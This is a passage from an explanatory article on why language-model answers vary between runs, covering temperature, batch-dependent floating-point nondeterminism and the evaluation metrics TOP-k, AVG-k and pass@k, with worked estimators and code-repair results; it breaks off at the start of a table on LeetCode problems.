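# Measuring how much a language model's answers vary from run to run: best-of-k success, average success and repeated attempts

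## Why one request can get different answers

A large language model is a program that produces text, including computer code, in reply to a written request. Researchers compare such models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a way to check whether each reply is right. The usual score is the share of tasks a model gets right when it tries each task once. But a model can succeed on a request and then fail when given the same request again, so the score depends partly on luck.

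To reduce the effect of luck, researchers have the model attempt each task several times and compute a score from all the attempts. Best-of-k success, or TOP-k, is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Average success, or AVG-k, is the share of attempts that succeed, averaged over the tasks. The names TOP-5 and AVG-5 come from a 2023 study of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, repairing faulty student programs. Two related measures are pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. These measures matter only because answers vary, partly because of how a model generates text and partly because of the computers that run it.

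### Tokens, probabilities and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time. Tokens are words, parts of words, punctuation marks and similar fragments, and a model's vocabulary typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. At each step the model takes in all the text so far, meaning the request and whatever it has already written, and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax formula converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

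p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which the user or the provider sets. A separate piece of software, the decoder, draws one token according to the probabilities and adds it to the end of the text, and then the step repeats.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case: a customer-service system choosing its next move in a refund dispute, with only four tokens in its vocabulary. The scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a clarifying question and −1.0 for denying the request. With the scores fixed, the temperature settles how far the first option leads:

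| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask to clarify | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

At temperature 1, the decoder picks something other than the most likely move more than a third of the time. The chance that two separate runs make the same move is the sum of the squared probabilities in that temperature's row. It is about 76% at temperature 0.5, 47% at 1 and 32% at 2. A real reply can take hundreds or thousands of such steps, but at many of them one token is so probable that runs rarely diverge there.

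The decoder picks each token using a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic algorithm whose output looks random. The generator produces a number between 0 and 1, which determines the token. In the toy case at temperature 1, a number below 0.637 selects the order lookup, and one from 0.637 up to 0.839 selects the escalation. The same seed produces the same sequence of numbers, so sampling is repeatable in principle, as long as the probabilities stay the same.

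Many decoders also discard unlikely tokens before drawing the next one. One common method, top-k sampling, keeps only the k most probable tokens. It is unrelated to the TOP-k measure.

At temperature 0, the formula would divide by zero, so software usually picks the highest-scoring token every time instead. This is called greedy decoding, and it uses no random numbers.

### How one token changes everything after it

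A model computes each token from the text before it, including the tokens it has already generated. Once two runs differ by a single token, all later probabilities can differ too. The effect is larger in agents, which are systems in which a model issues commands and uses the results to continue, because a different word can lead to a different command, which returns different information.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, recorded this in detail. They ran three models ten times each, in several configurations, on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks in which an agent must resolve a reported issue in a real software project. In one task, an agent using Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 had to modify Paginator, a class in the web framework Django that divides long lists into pages, so that programmers could loop over the pages directly.

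Two runs produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run assumed a file path and searched that one file. The second searched a whole directory and looked over more of the code. Both were still on the right track, but the first run then inserted the new method in the wrong place, broke the Python syntax and failed the task. The second run found the correct place and succeeded.

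Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the failure to the wording at token 94. That is plausible, but one pair of runs cannot prove it, because the two runs differed in many other ways after that point. Only repeated runs continuing from each version of the wording would show how much it mattered. The pair does show that the same model, given the same request at a temperature of 0, can fail in one run and succeed in another.

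Runs usually diverged early. With the same agent software, runs of DeepSWE-preview at its recommended temperature of 1.0 first diverged at a median of token 5, counted after the shared instructions. Lowering the temperature to 0 moved the median to token 56. For Qwen3-32B, lowering the temperature from 0.6 to 0 moved it from token 9 to token 32. The runs continued well past these points, and even at temperature 0, scores for the whole benchmark differed by several percentage points from run to run.

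### Temperature 0 before anyone had explained it

Researchers had noticed the problem some years earlier. In *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023), Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write five programs for each of 829 programming problems from three benchmarks. They ran every program on the problem's tests and compared the outputs, whether or not they were correct. The figures below come from the 2025 journal version and are for GPT-3.5, which newer models have long since surpassed, so they are best treated as historical.

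| | CodeContests | APPS | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of problems | 165 | 500 | 164 |
| Problems with no test on which all five programs agreed, temperature 1 | 75.8% | 51.0% | 47.6% |
| The same, temperature 0 | 43.6% | 27.4% | 18.3% |
| Average agreement between two programs, temperature 1 | 27% | 47% | 67% |
| Average gap between best and worst pass rate, temperature 1 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
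| Problems where one program passed every test and another none, temperature 1 | 3.6% | 10.4% | 39.6% |

In the second row, Ouyang and colleagues count test output as equal only when all five programs agree. Their phrase "zero equal test output" therefore doesn't mean that no two programs agreed, and the fourth row shows that pairs of programs often did.

The pass rate in the last two rows is the share of a problem's tests that a program passes. It varied most on HumanEval, even though the programs' outputs were most alike there. This is because CodeContests is much harder. Most programs failed on it, so their pass rates were similarly low however much their outputs differed. HumanEval also has only about nine tests per problem, compared with some 200 for CodeContests, which probably makes it easier for a program to pass all of them or none. On roughly two in five HumanEval problems, a user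 who sent the request once could have received either a program that passed every test or one that passed none.

Lowering the temperature to 0 made the programs more alike without making them much better or worse. On CodeContests, the average pass rate was 0.15 at temperature 0 and 0.16 at temperature 1. Some variation remained at temperature 0, and its cause was unknown at the time. Ouyang and colleagues suggested several possible causes, including floating-point arithmetic, unreliable GPU calculations and a design in which different parts of the model handle different tokens.

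### Rounding, batches and hardware

In September 2025, Horace He gave a fuller explanation in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, starting with rounding. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of digits. With three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Because each sum is rounded, the order of the additions can change the result. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1.

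Rounding explains how two orders of addition can give two results, but something must still change the order. He showed that the order does not normally depend on which core of a graphics processor, or GPU, finishes first, although many engineers had blamed this effect of parallel computing. The calculations that a model performs to produce a token typically avoid adding each core's part of a sum as soon as it is ready, and the same matrix multiplication, repeated a thousand times on a GPU, gave exactly the same result each time.

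The change comes from other people's requests. A server handles many requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, known as kernels, divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes to keep all the cores busy. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. If the request is alone, two cores share the work and compute (a + b) + (c + d). In a batch of four, there is enough work to keep every core busy, so a single core adds a, b, c and d in sequence. The two totals can differ in their last digits. This usually doesn't change the answer, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, it can reverse their order, and greedy decoding then picks the other token.

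Thinking Machines Lab requested 1,000 replies to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from a large Qwen3 model at temperature 0, each 1,000 tokens long, and got 80 different versions. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then gave Feynman's birthplace, which 992 wrote as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The replies must have diverged again later to produce 80 versions. When the researchers switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

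Later experiments fit the same account. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two replies to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but after that most pairs differed again almost immediately. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the server load altered the final answer on 33 of the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark (2.5%).

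Conditions other than batch size can also change the arithmetic. Yuan et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that outputs diverge with the hardware, software and numerical precision. Splitting a model across a different number of GPUs can have the same effect. The experiments in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) gave results that were identical to the last bit when the inputs, GPU model, software versions, number format and split across GPUs all stayed the same. Someone who uses a model through a company's online service controls none of this and usually cannot see it.

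### Making the output repeatable

The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, built on the new kernels within two weeks (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). vLLM, a similar program, now has an optional batch-invariant mode, which is still labelled as beta in its *Batch Invariance* documentation. The Chinese company DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels into both the training and the running of its models, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports little loss of speed.

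Deterministic modes do not yet cover every case. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested those of vLLM and SGLang in two configurations each. They varied the batch, how the server split the prompt, and its reuse of earlier calculations. They also compared scores computed one token at a time with scores for the same text processed all at once. Three of the four configurations gave identical scores in every test with Llama3.1-8B, but all four showed mismatches in every kind of test with Gemma3-4B. Identical scores are a stricter standard than most evaluations need, since a tiny difference in scores often leaves the chosen token unchanged.

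Speed has been the other obstacle to repeatable output. Xin and colleagues found that existing deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Their system, published in November 2026, reduced this to between 1.04 and 1.17 times by fixing only the kernel choices that depend on the batch. If that holds up in wider use, speed will no longer be much of a reason to accept unrepeatable output.

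Repeatable output lets one research group reproduce another's results exactly, but a score can still depend on luck. With greedy decoding on a fully deterministic system, five attempts at a task all give the same answer, and that answer might have been different on another type of GPU. Measuring how often a model succeeds requires attempts that can differ, which in practice means sampling at a temperature above 0 with a new seed each time.

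### From varying answers to a table of outcomes

Program repair is convenient for studying this variation because a computer can check the answers. The model receives a faulty program, often with a description of what it should do, and returns a corrected version, or patch. A test suite runs the patched program on a set of inputs and checks the outputs. The attempt counts as a success if the program passes every test.

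In *Fight Fire with Fire*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT several programs, including a short Java function that should return the numbers from 0 to n with spaces between them. The faulty version leaves out the spaces, so for n = 3 it returns 0123. In one attempt, a model might add a space after every number, leaving an extra space at the end that would fail a test comparing the text exactly. In another, it might add spaces only between the numbers and pass. A test suite can also accept a patch with an error the tests don't cover, which is called a false pass, so Yu and colleagues also had three experienced developers read the repaired programs.

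Each task has a success rate, p, which is the probability that a fresh attempt succeeds with a fixed model and setup. The setup includes the wording of the request, the tools available and the temperature. Changing the temperature can change p as well as how much the answers vary. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks on average at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0 with the same agent software.

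Nobody can observe p directly. What researchers have is a table with a row for each task and a column for each attempt. The following one is invented, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

| Task | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Attempt 5 | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

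Each column is one run through the whole set of tasks. A researcher who made only the second run would report a score of 25%, and one who made only the fourth would report 75%. All the measures in this field come from a table like this. Nine of the 20 attempts succeeded, so AVG-5 is 45%. Three of the four tasks have at least one success, so TOP-5 is 75%. Only task A succeeded every time, so the share of tasks that always succeeded is 25%. In general, there are N tasks with n attempts at each, and c_i is the number of successes on task i.

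The natural estimate of a task's success rate is c_i / n, the share of its attempts that succeeded. For task B that is 3/5, or 0.6. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the quantity it estimates. If the attempts are independent, it is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

Since p is unknown, we substitute its estimate. For task B, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 5), or about 0.22, so the observed result is quite compatible with a true success rate of 0.4 or 0.8. Twenty attempts with the same share of successes would reduce the standard error to about 0.11, because halving it takes four times as many attempts.

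Substituting the estimate for p doesn't work when the estimate is 0 or 1. The model failed task D on all five attempts, so the formula gives a standard error of zero, which would mean the model can never do the task. But a model with a true success rate of 0.2 would still fail five times in a row with probability 0.8^5, or about one time in three.

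## How best-of-k success and average success are defined and estimated

In *Is ChatGPT the Ultimate Programming Assistant*, Tian, Lu and colleagues (2023) sent each task to ChatGPT in five independent conversations and defined two scores, TOP-5 and AVG-5. A task's TOP-5 is 1 if any of the five attempts succeeds and 0 otherwise, and its AVG-5 is the share of attempts that succeed. Benchmark scores are the averages of these values over all tasks.

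With k attempts at each of N tasks, and c_i successes on task i, the definitions are:

AVG-k = (1/N) × Σ_i (c_i / k)

TOP-k = (number of tasks with c_i ≥ 1) / N

For the four programs in the invented table above, this gives:

| Program | Successes in five attempts | Value for AVG-5 | Value for TOP-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1.0 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |
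| Average | | 0.45 | 0.75 |

TOP-5 gives program C, which the model fixed once, the same credit as program A, which it fixed every time, while AVG-5 gives C a fifth of the credit it gives A. The system for repairing student programs in *Peer-aided Repairer* (2024) also makes five attempts in new conversations, but it counts a program as fixed only if at least three of the five replies are correct. By that rule, the model in the table fixed A and B, for a score of 50%.

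### The probabilities behind the scores

Each score estimates a probability. If a task has success rate p, the share of attempts that succeed is p on average, however many attempts there are. For TOP-k, it is easier to start with failure. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

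How fast this grows with k depends on p. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex, an early OpenAI model trained on code, on the programming problems of the HumanEval benchmark. They printed three of the problems with the model's success rates, which were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The formula gives these chances of at least one success:

| Success rate p | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 100 attempts |
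|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

Most of the gain from making five attempts comes from the problem of middle difficulty. The hardest problem gains almost nothing, and the easiest gains little.

For the same model and tasks, an AVG-16 estimates the same quantity as an AVG-5, but more precisely. A TOP-16 will usually be higher than a TOP-5 because the two scores estimate different quantities.

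### How far apart the two scores can be

Some relations between the scores hold in any table of outcomes, whether or not the attempts are independent. Take one task with c successes in k attempts. Its value for AVG-k is c/k, which is at most 1, and its value for TOP-k is 1 whenever c is at least 1. So the AVG-k value never exceeds the TOP-k value, and the TOP-k value never exceeds c, which is k times the AVG-k value. Averaging over the tasks gives

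AVG-k ≤ TOP-k ≤ k × AVG-k

TOP-k and AVG-k are equal when the model solves each task either on all attempts or on none. TOP-k reaches its upper limit, k times AVG-k, when every solved task has exactly one success. Because no score can exceed 1, this limit is informative only when AVG-k is below 1/k. In the example, the limit is 5 × 0.45 = 2.25, which is too high to be informative. If AVG-5 is 6%, however, TOP-5 cannot be above 30%. These limits also help in checking published figures, since a TOP-5 below the AVG-5 for the same attempts must be a mistake.

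Dividing one score by the other gives something useful as well. AVG-k is the total of the tasks' success shares divided by N, and TOP-k is the number of solved tasks divided by N. The N cancels, and unsolved tasks add nothing to the total, so

AVG-k / TOP-k = average share of successful attempts on the tasks solved at least once

In the example this is 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6, which matches the average of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2 for programs A, B and C. Readers can therefore use two published numbers to work out how dependably a model repeats its successes, without seeing the table.

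The ratio is exact for the attempts already made, but it overestimates how often new attempts at the same tasks will succeed. It includes only tasks the model solved at least once, which favours tasks on which the model was lucky. For example, if the true success rate is 0.2 on every task and the model makes five attempts at each, the ratio will be about 0.2 / 0.67, or 0.30.

### TOP-5 and robustness

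Tian and colleagues wrote that TOP-5 "indicates the robustness of an approach". Two imaginary models show the difficulty with this. The erratic model succeeds one time in five on every task. The steady model always solves 67% of the tasks and never solves the others. On a large benchmark they would score about as follows:

| | Erratic model | Steady model |
|---|---|---|
| TOP-5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| AVG-5 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
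| Share of tasks with at least three successes in five | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| AVG-5 / TOP-5 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The erratic model answers a single request wrongly four times out of five, yet its TOP-5 is as good as the steady model's. With ten attempts per task, the erratic model's best-of-k score would rise to 0.89 without any change in the model.

More randomness can raise TOP-5. Tian and colleagues themselves recommend more varied output because it makes a correct solution more likely to appear among several attempts. That advice is sensible for a programmer who can test every suggestion, but it is hard to reconcile with calling TOP-5 a measure of robustness.

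Robustness more often means that a system keeps working when conditions change, for example when a user words the request differently. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) distinguishes it from consistency, which is how regularly a system succeeds when it repeats the same task. The five attempts behind a TOP-5 score all use the same request, so they provide no evidence about changed conditions. A better term for what TOP-5 measures is "coverage", which Milletarì and Kundu use for what pass@k measures at larger k. Coverage is how many of the tasks the model has an appreciable chance of solving.

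AVG-5 is a better guide to consistency, but only near its extremes. Tian and colleagues say that a high AVG-5 shows that a model consistently produces correct solutions, which is true when the score is close to 1, because few attempts can have failed. But a model could score 0.6 either by fixing every program in three of five attempts or by fixing the same 60% of programs every time. Dividing AVG-5 by the best-of-5 score distinguishes these cases, giving 0.6 for the first and 1 for the second.

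### The origin of pass@k

Researchers were already giving systems several chances to write a program that passes its tests before ChatGPT was released. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) built a system that translated pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in ordinary English, into C++. The system generated up to 100 possible translations of each line, combined these into whole programs and tested the programs in order, starting with the most probable. Kulal and colleagues reported the "success rate at B", the share of programs translated correctly within B trials. The rate was about 25% for the most probable combination alone and 44.7% within 100 trials.

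In each of those trials, the system tested the most probable combination it had not yet tried, so the trials were not independent. In the improved versions, an error message from one trial also affected which combination the system tested next. Chen and colleagues credited Kulal and colleagues with the measure, called it pass@k, and applied it to attempts that Codex generated independently.

Chen and colleagues also changed how pass@k is calculated. The direct method, TOP-k, is to make k attempts at each task and count the tasks with at least one success. They noted that this count can vary a great deal from one experiment to the next, so they made n = 200 attempts per problem and used them all to estimate pass@k for values of k up to 100.

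### Deriving the estimator

Suppose that c of the n attempts at a task succeeded. Now choose k of the n attempts at random, never taking the same one twice. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n. Since n − c attempts failed, C(n − c, k) of the possible choices contain only failures. The share of choices with at least one success is therefore

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

This is the estimate of pass@k for the task. If there are fewer than k failures, every choice of k answers must include a success, so C(n − c, k) is 0 and the estimate is 1.

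The estimator is unbiased, which means that it is right on average over many repetitions of the experiment. Any choice of k attempts, such as the first k, includes a success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, because the attempts are independent. The estimate is an average over all such choices, so its expected value is also 1 − (1 − p)^k. The choices overlap, but that affects only how much the estimate varies.

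Chen and colleagues prove the same thing with algebra. The number of successes follows a binomial distribution, so the expected share of choices that contain only failures is

Σ_i C(n − i, k) / C(n, k) × C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i)

where i runs from 0 to n − k. The product of the first two factors, C(n − i, k) / C(n, k) × C(n, i), simplifies to C(n − k, i). Taking (1 − p)^k outside the sum leaves

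(1 − p)^k × Σ_i C(n − k, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − k − i)

The remaining terms are the probabilities of every possible number of successes in n − k attempts, so they sum to 1. The result is (1 − p)^k, the probability that k fresh attempts all fail.

Both of the older scores are special cases of this formula. When k = n, the only possible choice is all the attempts, so the estimate is 1 if any of them succeeded and 0 otherwise. *N-GRPO* (2026) notes this about its Pass@32 scores, which come from 32 attempts per problem. TOP-k is therefore the estimate of pass@k that uses the fewest possible attempts. When k = 1, the formula reduces to c/n, so AVG-n estimates pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

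Values of k between 1 and n fill in the gap. For the four programs, the five attempts already made give:

| k | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.575 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

The averages start at AVG-5 and end at TOP-5.

### Why the simpler formula is biased

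A simpler method, called a plug-in estimate, puts the estimated success rate c/n into the formula for at least one success, giving 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. The result can differ noticeably from that of Chen and colleagues' estimator. If a model succeeds on two of ten attempts, the plug-in estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 0.8^5, or 0.67, while Chen and colleagues' estimator gives 1 − C(8, 5) / C(10, 5) = 1 − 56/252, or 0.78.

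The two formulas differ in whether the same attempt can be drawn more than once when five are drawn from the ten. The plug-in formula allows repeats, so every draw has the same 8/10 chance of being a failure, and the chance of drawing five failures is (8/10)⁵, or 0.33. Chen and colleagues' estimator doesn't allow repeats, so fewer failures remain after each one is drawn, and the chance is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6, or 0.22.

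One example cannot show which estimate is closer to the truth, because the true success rate is unknown. For that we need to fix p and ask what each formula gives on average. The following figures are for a task with p = 0.2, so that the true pass@5 is 0.67:

| Attempts n | Average plug-in estimate | Average unbiased estimate | Standard deviation of unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
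| 10 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.12 |

The plug-in estimate is too low on average because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises. When c/n is too high by chance, the estimate rises by less than it falls when c/n is too low by the same amount. Chen and colleagues found that the estimate is still too low even when n is more than five times k. This makes comparisons between papers unfair, since the same model appears to improve when researchers make more attempts.

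*QuestA* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, rejects the plug-in formula for a different reason, its "excessive variance". But for the task above, the plug-in estimate varies less than the unbiased one. With five attempts, its standard deviation is 0.38, compared with 0.47, and it is usually closer to the true value. Its bias becomes a problem when we average over many tasks. With 100 such tasks, the random errors largely cancel and the standard deviation of the plug-in average falls to about 0.04, but that average is still 0.15 too low.

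### What extra attempts buy

With five attempts at a task, TOP-5 can only be 0 or 1. At p = 0.2 it is 1 with probability 0.67, so its standard deviation is √(0.67 × 0.33), or 0.47. With ten attempts, the estimator's standard deviation falls to 0.29. Splitting the ten into two separate groups of five and averaging the results would give 0.33. The estimator does slightly better because it uses all 252 possible groups of five, but the gain is small because the groups overlap so much.

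*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) and Milletarì and Kundu both give an exact formula for the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Writing h(c) for the estimate that results from c successes, it is

Σ_c h(c)² × C(n, c) × p^c × (1 − p)^(n − c) − (1 − (1 − p)^k)²

In practice we have to substitute c/n for p, so the estimated standard error is misleadingly zero when every attempt fails. The simpler standard error described earlier has the same problem.

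AVG-k is less noisy than TOP-k. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) gives the variance of AVG-k as approximately p(1 − p) / (Qk) for Q problems with k attempts each. With 100 tasks at p = 0.2 and five attempts each, the standard error is 0.018 for AVG-5 and 0.047 for TOP-5. TOP-5 also responds more strongly to a real improvement, since near p = 0.2, raising the success rate by one percentage point raises the expected TOP-5 by about two points. This only partly offsets its larger standard error, so AVG-5 still detects small changes in p more reliably.

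In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) examined how noise affects model rankings. They note that pass@k is especially unstable when k is close to the number of attempts. When they ranked 11 models by pass@k on questions from two mathematics competitions, the ranking took an average of about 70 attempts per question to settle into its final order on HMMT and 49 on BrUMO. Their own method, which always ranks models in the same order as average success, took about 44 and 27. The test somewhat favours average success, because they used the ranking by average success over 80 attempts as the correct one. The model with the highest average success may not be the one with the best chance of solving a problem in eight tries.

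A common way to reduce noise in pass@k estimates is to make more than k attempts. The *QuestA* experiments used at least twice k. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) calculates the largest possible error for each of its benchmarks and recommends making two to four times k attempts.

### Calculating per task before averaging

The formulas for pass@k apply to one task at a time, so we score a benchmark by averaging the estimates for each task. Combining the tasks before applying the formula can give a very different answer. In the example with four programs, the model solved three, so TOP-5 is 0.75. Putting the average success rate of 0.45 into 1 − (1 − p)^5 gives 0.95 instead. Pooling the 20 attempts and applying the unbiased estimator to the nine successes gives 0.97.

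Both calculations treat the four programs as equally difficult, with a 45% chance of success on each. But the model solved A every time and never solved D, so extra attempts made no difference on either. The error is largest when tasks are very easy or impossible. If a model always solves one task and never solves another, its average success rate and true pass@5 are both 0.5, but applying the formula to the average gives 0.97.

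This error inflates the score unless every task has the same success rate. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) shows the correct procedure for a set of two problems, computing a separate curve of 1 − (1 − p)^k for each problem and then averaging the curves. Chen and colleagues' definition also applies the formula to each problem before averaging, although this is easy to miss in compact notation.

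Another mistake, which *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises, is to set n to the number of test cases for one program instead of the number of attempts. Suppose a repaired program passes eight of ten tests, which counts as a failure. Entering n = 10, c = 8 and k = 5 into the formula gives a perfect score of 1, because only two tests failed and any five must include at least one that passed. The test cases all check the same program, so they don't show what another attempt would produce.

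### Similar names for different things

The same calculations appear under several names. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) reports "Pass@K" and "Average@K", which it defines as TOP-k and AVG-k. In *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair* (2025), pass@k is also simply the share of bugs that at least one of the first k attempts fixed. *Hierarchical Knowledge Injection for Improving LLM-based Program Repair* (2025) uses Chen and colleagues' estimator, with ten attempts per bug and k equal to 1, 3 or 5. It also reports the number of bugs fixed at least once, which is TOP-10 multiplied by the number of bugs.

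*When Fine-Tuning LLMs Meets Data Privacy* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2024) reports Top@10 and Pass@10 as separate measures of program repair. The two would be identical with exactly ten attempts per task.

| Quantity | Names in use |
|---|---|
| Share of attempts that succeed, averaged over tasks | AVG-k, Avg@K, Average@K, Mean@n |
| Share of tasks with at least one success in exactly k attempts | TOP-k, Top@k, sometimes Pass@K |
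| Probability of at least one success in k attempts, estimated from n attempts | pass@k |

A reader who sees "pass@5" therefore needs to know how many attempts the researchers made. If they made five, the score is TOP-5, which is noisy.

Descriptions in words can also be misleading. *CREF* (2024) is a later study of program repair that reuses both of Tian and colleagues' scores. It describes AVG-5 as the mean number of accurate repairs across five trials. Taken literally, that definition gives 2.25 for the four programs instead of 0.45.

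The name TOP-k also resembles those of several unrelated ideas, including top-k sampling, the token filter described earlier. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) uses both kinds of k in its evaluation settings. It reports Avg@16 on several benchmarks, with top-k set to −1, which switches the token filter off.

In image classification, top-5 accuracy is the share of pictures for which the correct label is among the five that a program ranks as most likely. The program processes each picture once, so the five answers come from a single attempt and are always different. By contrast, five independent attempts by a language model can all contain the same mistake.

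Search engines and many older program-repair tools produce ranked lists, with the most promising result first. *MORepair* (2024) defines TOP-k in these terms, as success among the "top k candidate patches". It justifies k = 5 with an earlier finding that most developers give up on an automated debugging tool if it fails to identify the bug within five attempts. Tian and colleagues give a similar reason for choosing five. But independent attempts are not ranked. The first is no more likely to be correct than the fifth, so TOP-1 measures the result of an ordinary attempt rather than the tool's best guess. Developers' patience may be a good reason to stop at five suggestions, but making five independent attempts does not determine which one developers should read first.

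## What the two measures showed in code repair

### ChatGPT on 1,783 student programs

By 2023, most collections of bugs for testing program repair had been online for years, so a language model could have seen the fixes during training. For their study of ChatGPT, Tian and colleagues chose a collection whose fixes were not public. It holds 1,783 faulty Python programs that undergraduates at the National University of Singapore submitted for five assignments, such as removing duplicates from a list. A repair had to pass all the instructors' tests, about nine per assignment.

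The model was gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 with its default settings. GPT-4 already existed, but OpenAI limited how many requests a user could send, and some users were reporting unstable results. Each request contained the faulty code and an instruction to fix its bugs. One student's function, for example, collected the distinct elements of a list correctly but never returned them. The model received each program in five independent conversations, for a total of 8,915 attempts.

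Tian and colleagues also tested Codex and Refactory. Refactory repairs student programs without using a language model. It takes correct solutions to the same assignment, restructures them to match the faulty program and uses them to build a patch. Its five attempts used the five correct programs closest to the faulty one.

| Assignment | Programs | ChatGPT TOP-5 | ChatGPT AVG-5 | Codex TOP-5 | Codex AVG-5 | Refactory, best of five |
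|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential search | 575 | 82.4% | 58.5% | 63.7% | 20.2% | 99.0% |
| Unique dates and months | 435 | 76.6% | 45.5% | 60.7% | 20.1% | 78.1% |
| Duplicate elimination | 308 | 98.1% | 82.9% | 85.4% | 44.0% | 97.4% |
| Sorting tuples | 357 | 78.7% | 51.7% | 60.2% | 27.2% | 88.2% |
| Top k elements | 108 | 100% | 90.4% | 60.2% | 21.9% | 88.0% |
| All programs | 1,783 | 84.0% | 60.1% | 65.8% | 25.8% | 90.8% |

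ChatGPT led Codex by 18 percentage points in TOP-5 and by 34 in AVG-5. Codex fixed about two thirds of the programs at least once in five attempts, but only about a quarter of its patches were correct. On the programs it fixed at least once, it succeeded in 39% of attempts, compared with 72% for ChatGPT. A student who used only the first reply would have been more than twice as likely to get a correct patch from ChatGPT as from Codex, but ChatGPT's advantage would have been moderate for a student who tested five patches from each.

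Comparing Codex's TOP-5 (65.8%) with ChatGPT's AVG-5 (60.1%) would wrongly put Codex, the weaker model, ahead.

The comparison with Refactory needs more care because its five patches start from five different solutions and are not random draws from one process. Tian and colleagues reported no AVG-5 for it. Comparing the best of five is reasonable for an instructor who already has tests and can use them to reject bad patches from either tool. It is a less even comparison of repair ability, because Refactory had correct solutions to work from while ChatGPT was given only the faulty program, although its training data may have included solutions to such common exercises. Refactory's overall lead came mostly from the assignments on sequential search and sorting tuples, and ChatGPT was ahead on two of the others.

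### Old and new LeetCode problems

In the same study, Tian and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write programs from scratch for problems on LeetCode, a website where programmers practise. They drew one set of 120 problems from 2016–2020 and another of 120 from 2022, each with 40 problems at each level of difficulty. ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2021, so it could have included solutions only to the older set.

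| Difficulty | Solved at least once in five, 2016–2020 | Solved at least once in five, 2022 | AVG-5, 2016–2020 | AVG-5, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
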